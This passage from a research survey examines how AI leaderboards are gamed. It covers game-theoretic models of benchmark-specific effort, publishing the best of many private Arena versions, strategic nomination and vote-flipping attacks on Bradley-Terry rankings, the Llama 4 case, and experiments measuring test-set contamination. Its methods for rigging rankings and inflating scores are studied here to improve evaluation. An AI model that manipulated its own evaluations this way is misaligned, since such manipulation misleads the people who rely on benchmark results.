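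They describe a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The leaderboard's designer first announces how it will test models. The developers then choose, all at once, how much benchmark-specific effort *e* to make. Every language model has a latent quality, which the developers know and the designer does not, and a model's score rises with both quality and effort. Developer *i* receives a reward *R* that depends only on rank, and pays the cost of its effort:

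$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two developers compete for first place, worth 10, and second place, worth 4, and the second developer has a slightly weaker model. If neither makes any effort, the better model wins. But if the weaker side can take the lead with 2 units of effort, measured on the same scale as the rewards, it gains 6 in reward for 2 in effort, so it does. The other developer then adds a little effort to retake the lead, and both keep raising their effort until first place is no longer worth the effort to the weaker side, which cuts its effort to zero. The stronger side can now win without effort, so it stops too. Both are then back where they started, and the cycle repeats without reaching an equilibrium.

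The general proof follows the same logic. Chen and colleagues first show that in any equilibrium the scores must rank models by latent quality, because the developer of a better model can always match a rival's improvement with no more effort. The developer in last place therefore gains nothing from its effort and should make none. The developer just above it can then keep its place without effort, so it should also stop, and so on up the ranking. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which no developer makes any benchmark-specific effort, and even this is not an equilibrium if at least one developer could gain by overtaking the one above it.

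The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks induce games without an equilibrium, but the theorem assumes that overtaking costs less than the gain in reward for at least one neighbouring pair. The theorem also covers only developers who each choose a fixed level of effort, so it does not rule out equilibria in which they randomize. Economists have found such equilibria in similar contests, such as auctions where losers also pay their bids.

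The condition is most likely to hold when scores are close together and moving up one place brings a large reward. Chen and colleagues give the examples of saturated tests and very hard tests on which all models do badly. They conclude that the main danger is developers endlessly making small adjustments to overtake each other, rather than a stable but wrong ranking.

This result only partly supports the neglect argument. Money spent on such a race improves nobody's life and might have paid for studies of bias. But latent quality in this game means capability, and the players' payoffs don't depend on societal effects, so the theorem cannot show that developers would otherwise have spent the money on societal impact.

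The game leaves out other ways developers can raise their rankings. One is to test many versions privately and then submit the best, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyses. Another is to train on test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this as an election with datasets as voters and models as candidates, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to win.

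### Giving every model the same preparation

Chen and colleagues' proposed cure is tune-before-test, the common training that Hardt recommends, in which the designer tunes every submitted model on the same small set of examples before scoring. This works because practice has diminishing returns. A model that has never seen the format improves quickly, while one that has already practised improves slowly, so a developer's private practice adds little once everyone has had the designer's. A ranking is stable when, for every rank *k*,

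$$c(\text{effort needed to overtake rank } k-1) \;\geq\; R_{k-1} - R_k$$

More preparation raises only the left side of the inequality. Once preparation passes some threshold, the inequality holds for every neighbouring pair. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which no developer makes any benchmark-specific effort and the ranking follows latent quality.

The proof assumes, among other things, that closing the gap never gets easier for a weaker model as scores rise. To check the assumptions, Chen and colleagues took five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each on the practice data of nine benchmarks, using size as a stand-in for quality. The assumptions largely held, with a few anomalies. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking if the designer did nothing.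 If the designer first gave every model the same 3,000 steps of preparation, a developer would have needed 384,668 extra steps.

The second figure comes from extending fitted curves more than a hundredfold beyond runs of at most 3,000 steps, so it is better read as "very many" than as a measurement. The models were also all from one family and differed greatly in size. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, smaller models could not catch up with larger ones with any amount of practice, so the original leaderboard would already have been stable. Rival developers' best models are probably much closer in quality than these models were.

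Wang and Heckel (2026) provide more evidence on the protocol, which they call train-before-test, in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Their version needs no separate training set. The model first practises on one question with a known answer. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever its reply agrees with the majority of its attempts.

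A group of models ranked very differently on two mathematics tests before this preparation, but much more similarly after it. Wang and Heckel also compared the 7-billion-parameter base model of Qwen2.5-Math with versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. Those versions led by about 27 points on average in the published results, but the gap almost vanished after equal preparation. The procedure does not erase every difference, since models trained on the output of DeepSeek's stronger R1 model kept an advantage.

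These results suggest that a good part of some reported progress came from familiarity with the task. They do not test the game's central prediction, that developers would stop tuning for the benchmark once they knew about the common preparation. Wang and Heckel found a weakness in the version that Chen and colleagues describe, in which the designer supplies worked examples. One model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by over 16% with the choice of training data, so a designer who picks the data could tilt the ranking, perhaps without meaning to. Developers might respond by building models that gain unusually much from the preparation. The game does not allow for this because it treats the effect of practice as the sum of the developer's and the designer's.

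The method is also hard to apply in practice, because a designer can tune only models whose parameters it can adjust, and the makers of the leading models keep theirs private. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes computing power and may confuse what a model can already do with how well it adapts. Even if it works perfectly, it only ranks models accurately by capability and doesn't change how much societal effects count.

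### Whether competition makes models alike

If every developer chases the same score, their models might also become alike, which would leave users with little choice and spread the same omissions everywhere. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, examine when this would happen. In their game, *N* developers divide investment *x* among several capabilities, such as coding and creative writing, and each wants to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible:

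$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k v_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - c\Big(\sum_k x_{ik}\Big)$$

Here θ is the level a developer reaches in capability *k*, and *v* is that capability's weight in the evaluation. The function σ turns a lead into a chance of winning, as the Bradley-Terry formula does. Developers differ in how well they turn investment into capability.

If developers are equally good at everything, there is an equilibrium in which they build the same model. Developers with different strengths can end up building different models. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two capabilities have equal weight, and each developer is four times as productive in its stronger capability as in the other. Each invests only in its stronger capability. At that level of investment, a little more would raise a developer's win rate by 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost per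 unit, while investing in the weaker capability would raise it by only 1/36.

Developers with different strengths can still produce similar models. In another example, two developers with very different methods end up with almost identical profiles because the evaluation gives one capability a weight of 0.65 and the other 0.35. Both reach about 0.3 on the first but only about 0.02 on the second, even though the second carries more than a third of the weight. In the two-item example with *M* as the identity, by contrast, results rose in proportion to the weights. A moderate weight on a societal item in an index may therefore not produce a moderate effort, since that depends on what else developers could improve with the same money.

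Raman and colleagues then looked at LMArena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, which cover 422 models from 59 organizations. To compare developers' relative strengths in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and instruction following, they adjusted for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. Overall, the developers' profiles were about as similar as chance would produce, but Google and Meta resembled each other. Both were relatively stronger in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic fell in a different group. Of 104 developer-category pairs, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter.

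Overall performance did converge. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Trailing by 10 more points in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in later releases, and checks suggested that measurement error alone did not explain this pattern.

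Use also became less concentrated among developers. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. They found that the effective number of developers, meaning the number of equal-sized developers that would give the same concentration of use, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's use, and software automatically chooses the model for some of its traffic.

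This is good news for people choosing a model, at least if the differences in ratings matter in their work. It is less informative about societal neglect, because none of the eight categories measures bias, privacy or energy use. Models that differ in creative writing could all handle the same minority language poorly. Raman and colleagues also say their data do not establish that evaluation caused the patterns. For example, developers might catch up in coding because customers pay for it.

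Raman and colleagues' game usually reaches a stable outcome under conditions where Chen and colleagues' does not, because it rewards developers for win rates, which rise smoothly as a model improves. Chen and colleagues' game rewards rank, which jumps when one model passes another. Real developers probably care about both, since a second-place model still attracts customers but first place gets more publicity. If rank matters a lot, the narrowing gaps on LMArena are a reason to expect more benchmark-specific effort, because developers now need less improvement to pass a rival.

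### From the games to real laboratories

All these games derive behaviour from assumed rewards, and real developers have rewards that no benchmark provides. Haupt and colleagues' model can take these in with one small change. Let *u* stand for what a developer gains from each item through customers, law, reputation or its staff's convictions. Its effort then responds to *v* + *u*, and the expected results become

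$$E[y] = M(v + u)$$

In the two-item example with no off-diagonal effect, an outside reward of 0.1 for the social item produces as much improvement as the best benchmark weight. With an off-diagonal entry of −0.2 and a capability weight of 0.4, the same outside reward produces a gain of only 0.02. So when a leaderboard ignores societal effects, developers neglect them only if outside rewards are weak or competition on capability outweighs those rewards.

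Published scores are not enough to determine *u* or the off-diagonal entries of *M*. Haupt and colleagues estimate rough stand-ins for the quantities in the formula, though not *M* itself. As part of an audit of whether test items serve workers' wishes, they estimate how easily developers could improve performance on individual items and how noisy those items are. But the models they used had 4 billion and 410 million parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and the items came from ordinary capability tests.

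The games also make simplifying assumptions about the players. Haupt and colleagues assume a single designer who wants the best for society, whereas companies run several of the best-known leaderboards and developers choose which results to advertise. Chen and colleagues assume that developers know the quality of one another's models and choose their level of effort once, but in practice developers release models repeatedly and keep much secret. A developer unsure of its rivals' strength might prepare for a benchmark just in case.

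One prediction is that developers should shift their effort when an index changes its weights, and this can be tested fairly directly. Artificial Analysis's removal of GPQA Diamond is a poor case because the leading models had already saturated it. A much better case would be the addition of a bias or privacy test to a prominent index on a known date. Researchers could compare progress on that test with progress on a similar test outside the index, and private versions of both would help them distinguish real improvement from practice. If progress was similar on both, the index was probably not driving the work.

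## How leaderboards are used and gamed

The games in the previous section assume that developers gain from a better score or a higher rank. Branford and Kraft list praise, downloads, citations and public trust among these gains. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) adds funding and revenue. Neither work measures any of these gains, and existing measurements mostly concern scores, not rank.

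### What a high score brings

The evidence from academic publishing is weak. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record results, searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. The share that used "state of the art" or a variant ranged from 20% to over 50%, depending on the conference. The search left out rejected papers, so it cannot show whether such a claim helps a paper get accepted. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) found that papers from shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same data, had the third-highest median citations of any type of paper in language processing. That finding is dated, and it doesn't separate winning entries from losing ones.

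Sales data are more informative. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied the versions of models sold through OpenRouter, the service whose traffic Raman and colleagues also examined. They estimated each version's capability *k* from its benchmark scores and related it to the version's share of traffic *s*. With price *p* included, and other features such as speed and developer held constant, their estimate is

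$$\frac{s}{s_0} \propto e^{2.74k}\,p^{-0.69}$$

where *s*₀ is the share of free and unmatched models. A version one standard deviation more capable than another would have about 15 times its share, and even a tenth of a standard deviation would bring about 30% more. Demand was most sensitive to capability in programming and least in trivia.

The median leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of the share that leading versions lost. The median leading version's revenue in dollars stayed roughly level over the first year only because the market grew about twelvefold.

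These figures show that customers favor capable models, but not how much a high leaderboard rank itself adds to demand. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can easily switch models and test them on their own work, so a model that owed its score to gaming might win few of them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that no model dominated across uses, which also suggests that buyers look beyond a single overall ranking. A researcher could isolate the effect of rank by comparing demand for models whose ratings narrowly put them in first place with demand for models that narrowly missed it.

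### How researchers use rankings they distrust

Some users give rankings little attention. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers (five doctoral students, two postdocs and one master's student) for 30 to 45 minutes each about how they choose language models. Three worked on language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems or privacy, and one in another field.

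Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one of them put the share at 90%. Seven also knew that companies can tune models for fixed tests. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted leaderboards yet still used them as "weak priors", or rough hints about which models to try. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own counts, in which five participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand and only three described using one to narrow their options. Distrusting leaderboards while still using them probably describes the few who knew them well better than it describes the whole group.

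All three language-processing researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models, while nobody in the other fields reported such pressure. One participant described reviewers asking why a study hadn't used larger models, which university budgets could not cover. When the interviewer asked what leaderboards lacked, seven participants said cost information. Some also asked for measures of environmental efficiency, and four wanted to know who the voters were. So there is some demand for societal information, although people can ask for it in an interview without having to act on it.

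Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that their eight participants cannot represent a profession. They recruited through one Canadian university and by referral, some participants already knew the interviewer, and one researcher did all the interviewing and coding. The participants also described their habits from memory. More important, they were choosing models for research, while the neglect argument is about the priorities of the companies that build models.

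### Publishing the best of many versions

Companies' conduct is easier to observe on Chatbot Arena, a voting site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on 2 million paired comparisons from the site, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, led the study.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under anonymous labels and publish only one version's score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports over 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models.

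Publishing only the best version raises the score even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating includes some luck. Suppose that *N* versions have the same true rating μ and that luck shifts each measured rating by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The expected best rating is then

$$\mu + \sigma d_N, \qquad d_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

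Here φ(*z*) is the density of the normal curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw falls below *z*. For the best version to be at *z*, one of the *N* versions must be there and the other *N* − 1 must be below it. The multiplier *d* depends only on *N*, but the gain in points also depends on σ.

| Versions tested | Multiplier *d* | Gain if σ = 5 | Gain if σ = 27 | Gain if σ = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
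| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 15 | 37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 42 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9 | 50 | 121 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 54 | 130 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 61 | 146 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. Going from 10 to 27 raises the multiplier by less than a third.

The table also shows that two figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* cannot describe the same simulation. The paper's summary of findings reports that testing ten versions in a simulation added about 100 points to the best score, which requires a σ of 65. Its fuller description gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, which requires a σ of 27. Arena objected in a published reply that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the numbers had nothing to do with the real site. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but any spread above zero produces some gain.

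The team also tried the method on the live site. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so Arena was right to call the gap ordinary noise. But a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained those places by luck. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

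### How much of the gain is luck

A realistic σ is best estimated from the votes themselves. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, repeatedly resampled 4,676 Arena battles. With a median of 163 battles per model, the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would gain 45 Elo points by chance. This gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so Messing projects a gain of about 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median when a model launches on the live site.

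Arena itself estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both estimates imply a σ of about 5, the smallest in the table. The top models are often a few points apart, so 10 points can still change their order, but a mediocre model could not reach the top by luck alone.

Messing found a bigger problem when a language model replaces human voters. With one judge model and one wording of its instructions, 27 tries would gain 41 points even at 3,464 votes, because more votes do not remove that judge's quirks. Averaging over three judges and five wordings cut the gain to 7 points.

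The calculation so far assumes that the versions are equally good. In practice they differ, so choosing the highest scorer selects for real quality as well as luck. If true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck has a standard deviation of 10, measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 22. The best of ten versions would then score about 34 points above average, with about 28 points from real quality and 7 from luck (figures are rounded). Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if voters' preferences match what users need, but if voters prefer flattery or cheerful formatting, the developer finds the version that pleases voters most.

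### Unequal access to voters' requests

Private testing also gives developers data, since they see the requests that voters send to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. The most heavily shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models included only 47.

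To test how much such data help, the team trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so the gain was mostly specific to the benchmark.

Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't carry over to the live ranking. It also disputed the data shares, saying that open models made up 40.9% of the site and that the study had left out open-weight models such as Llama. In the study's count, fully open models had 8.9% of the data and open-weight models had 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors'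 experience. That may be a good reason, but the practice still gives more data to the companies that already lead.

### What Arena changed

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing had been secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* from 2024 already let developers test unreleased models anonymously. In its reply, LMArena said that any developer could have tested several versions, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

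LMArena updated the policy in May 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Under the current rules, published in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), all developers may test multiple versions, as far as capacity allows. If Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. If a model is listed before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

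*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every tested version's score and setting a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's rules still require neither, so a developer can withdraw a weak version without outsiders learning of it. If Arena pools old and new votes, further voting shrinks a lucky gain of 10 points from 3,000 votes to about 5 after another 3,000, but the launch publicity may be over by then.

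### Changing a rank through other models

A developer can also raise a model's rank without improving it or relying on luck. Fleisig and colleagues studied strategic nomination, their term for doing this by adding other models to the leaderboard. It works because a Bradley-Terry ranking depends on how each model does against the whole field. When every pair meets equally often, a Bradley-Terry ranking is the same as a ranking by average win rate.

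Suppose model B beats model A in 60% of their battles. A wins 70% of its battles against a third model, C, and B wins 60% of its own against C. With one C on the leaderboard, A's average win rate is 55% and B's is 60%, so B ranks higher. With three identical copies of C, A's average rises to 62.5% while B's stays at 60%, so A overtakes B even though every vote is honest and voters who compare the two directly still prefer B.

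Fleisig and colleagues tested two ways to raise a target model's rank, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. The first was to add ten copies of whichever other model helped the target most. This usually moved the target up by one to seven places, though one model rose from 19th to 4th. The second, strategic prompting, adds battles in an area where the target does well. Extra battles in Hungarian moved a Reka model from 33rd to 18th. Together the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

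For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues tested these attacks on stored data, not on the live site. The prompting method added as many as 10,000 battles, about a tenth of the dataset, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. Arena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so an attack there would need far more. Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models reduced the largest jump caused by nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average jump rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

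When models are closely ranked, changing a few well-chosen votes can reorder them. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three of 57,477 Arena votes could change the top model. They searched for the most influential votes, and changing random ones had almost no effect on the overall ranking. A dishonest voter also has to recognise the anonymous models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports doing this with over 95% accuracy and estimates that about a thousand votes could alter a simulated ranking that had no defences such as bot detection. Neither study shows that a company has rigged the votes.

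### Llama 4 and FrontierMath

In the best-known case of a company stretching the rules, Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised the Arena score of a different version from the one the public could download. Meta's announcement called the version with the advertised score an experimental chat version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customized to appeal to voters. Arena added the public version to the site, released over 2,000 battles for inspection and promised to change its policy.

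Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets. In a later interview quoted by Branford and Kraft, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was describing selective presentation, which does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial.

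In December 2024 OpenAI promoted its o3 model partly with its score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that mathematicians had written for Epoch AI. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that both organizations kept this quiet until the o3 announcement. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu conceded that the group should have been more open, and said it was holding back some problems that OpenAI had not seen so that it could check results independently. Branford and Kraft treat both cases as signs that powerful companies use benchmarks for their own ends. The FrontierMath case is weaker evidence of gaming, because a hidden conflict of interest doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems.

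Meta's 27 private versions and its specially tuned model are good evidence that it valued a high rank enough to pursue it by means other than building a better product. They are much weaker evidence that this took resources from work on societal effects, because this kind of gaming can take little extra work or money. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out, developers usually have several candidate versions near the end of a project anyway, and Arena's volunteers grade them for free. Leaderboard data also don't show how companies divide their budgets.

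## Controlled experiments on how exposure to a test raises scores

Contamination raises a score by changing the model, which learns from the test items, whereas publishing the best of many versions raises a score without changing any of the models. Auditors usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that matches the test. A match shows that the model could have learned an answer, but not how many points this added to its score.

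A model that saw a test question in training might have answered it correctly anyway, or it may have retained nothing from seeing it once among billions of words. Comparing leaked questions with the rest of the test can't show whether the leak helped, because the questions people copy around the web may be easier. That alone could explain why a model gets 80% of the leaked questions right and 70% of the others. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for memorized text in general. In an existing model, it is hard to tell whether a sentence was memorized because it was simple or because the training data repeated it.

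The effect of exposure is the difference between a model's score and the score it would have had on the same questions if it had not seen them in training. Nobody can observe both scores in a single model, but a researcher who controls which questions enter the training data can compare models that are otherwise alike.

### The same task with and without exposure

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, built such a comparison from new tasks that no model could have seen. Each task is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. In a simple case, a program keeps every record whose value is at least some number, and the choices are 3, 5, 7 and 9. All four make a working program, but the right one is the number that a private list assigns to the task's code name. A model that hasn't seen the list has to guess.

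The experiment had four steps:

1. Singh ran all four versions of every program on hidden data. A task stayed in only if one value always gave the correct result and each of the others failed at least a quarter of the time.
2. Singh divided the tasks into halves A and B, balanced by type of program and by position of the right answer.
3. For each combination of model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour. Adapter A learned from the answers for half A and adapter B from those for half B. Both also trained on the same unrelated material.
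4. Both adapters then attempted every task. On a task from half A, adapter A was the exposed one and adapter B the unexposed one, and on half B the roles were reversed.

The estimated effect is the average difference over all *F* tasks:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f}\left(\bar{Y}_{f,\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_{f,\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

*Ȳ* is the share of 16 answers that were right. The same task appears on both sides, so easier questions cannot explain the difference. Neither can extra training, since both adapters had the same amount.

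Singh used two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and 2,048 task families, each consisting of one task in three wordings. The experiment produced 589,824 answers, counting those from the original models, which were included for reference.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
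| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Exposure raised the score in all four cases, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. The gain was almost as large when Singh paraphrased the task. When Singh renamed the tables, columns or data fields, the gain remained but was sometimes about half as large. But the code name and its answer stayed the same in all three wordings, so a model that had linked the two could still use the link. That is more like recalling a fact when the question is reworded than solving a new problem.

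The size of the gains is hard to generalize to real benchmarks. Each exposed answer appeared 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats, during the last stage of training, so no later training could displace it. Even so, if a model recalls a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and the gains in the table correspond to recalling only about 4% to 14% of the answers. Singh also scaled down the adapters' influence, by factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and used a more random setting for Gemma on SQL than elsewhere. These choices may partly explain the differences between the rows.

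The unexposed models also scored 25%, the same as chance, so nearly every task left room for improvement. A model that already answers 80% of a real test correctly can gain only on the remaining 20%, so recalling 14% of those answers would add less than 3 points. Singh trained one adapter per half in each case, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

### When the model has to write out a solution

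LeakScale uses multiple-choice questions with four options. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that require a full written answer. The researchers trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems.

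Models trained on up to ten copies of the test scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, even for models trained on 316 copies. These models had memorized solutions without learning to solve the problems. The apparent contrast with LeakScale is partly due to the rewording, which removed the text the models had memorized, while LeakScale's code names never changed.

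However, one copy of the test did leave a trace. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how well a model could predict the text of the MATH solutions after unlimited training on clean data. Almost all the contaminated models predicted the text better than this limit, including most of those trained on a single copy. The limit is rough because it depends on extending a fitted curve to infinity. Still, a test for traces of exposure could flag a model whose score had not risen.

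Memorized solutions are fragile because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can go wrong at any of them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' account, the average penalty for predicting token *t* of a memorized solution is roughly

$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

and the chance of reproducing all *T* tokens is about

$$P(T) \approx \exp\Big(-\sum_{t} L_t\Big)$$

If *E* is above zero, every token adds a fixed risk of error. With *E* at 0.01 and the other term ignored, the model has a 37% chance of reciting a 100-token solution correctly and a 2% chance for a 400-token one. If *E* is close to zero and α is above 1, the risk per token falls fast enough to keep the total risk limited, and the model can recite even very long solutions. This happened only with heavy contamination.

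Scores also depend on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Among models that had seen 316 copies, the largest lost about 45% of its accuracy on short solutions and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens. Asking for long answers and sampling them with some randomness therefore gives evaluators some protection from memorized solutions, though it would help less if a model had memorized only the short final answer.

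Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a widely used grading program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. This error is much larger than any gain in LeakScale and was unrelated to training data.

### When later training washes exposure out

Raising scores on multiple-choice tests takes far fewer copies. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven such benchmarks into the training data and held out 10,000 questions for comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the "Chinchilla" scaling law.

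| Copies of each question | Accuracy, 124 million parameters | Accuracy, 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 52% |
| 4 | 48% | 68% |
| 12 | 57% | 82% |
| 32 | 81% | 92% |
| 144 | 96% | 95% |

Four copies were enough to raise the small model's score by 6 points and the large model's by nearly 16. The results probably differ from those on MATH because a model can earn a point by slightly preferring the right option, whereas a written solution has to stay coherent for hundreds of tokens.

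But most current models train on far more text than this. Bordt and colleagues showed benchmark questions to a 124-million-parameter model early in a longer run, then continued training on fresh data. After about five times the Chinchilla amount, the advantage had vanished, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-7B, four copies of four benchmarks raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of that gain. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh data, forgetting stopped before the advantage had disappeared.

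Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all the parameters slightly at each update. With learning rate γ and decay setting λ, the share of an early update that remains in the parameters after *T* more steps is

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{T}(1-\gamma_i\lambda) \approx e^{-\bar{\gamma}\lambda T}$$

where γ̄ is the average learning rate. If γ̄ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. The models forgot faster than this formula predicts, because new updates also overwrite old ones. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. They could not test this directly.

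Later experiments agree that timing and repetition matter. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread test questions throughout the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Four copies added about 1 point to the score, but 144 copies still added 19. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and inserted randomly chosen texts into the training data at known rates. The models showed no measurable memory of text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and they retained text from the last quarter better than text spread throughout. A single copy could raise accuracy on some tests when the model trained on 100 billion tokens, but the effect was weaker with 500 billion.

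The Hubble experiment also connects inflated scores to privacy, one of the seven dimensions of social impact. Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies alongside the test questions, and the models memorized both. When a biography appeared 16 times, someone who knew the person's other details could recover a missing one from the larger model with close to 100% accuracy. A larger training set reduced both problems, so the same work could make scores more reliable and improve privacy. However, Bordt and colleagues caution that models may forget unique personal details differently from test questions.

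A model may still remember test answers after its score has returned to normal. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on five copies of a mathematics test and a coding test, then on more than 23 billion tokens of clean text. The gap between these models and models that had not seen the tests closed almost completely. It reopened to between 2 and 4 points in nearly every case after post-training on similar problems that included no test items. Post-training on worked solutions produced an advantage only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, also produced a smaller advantage on related tests that had not leaked.

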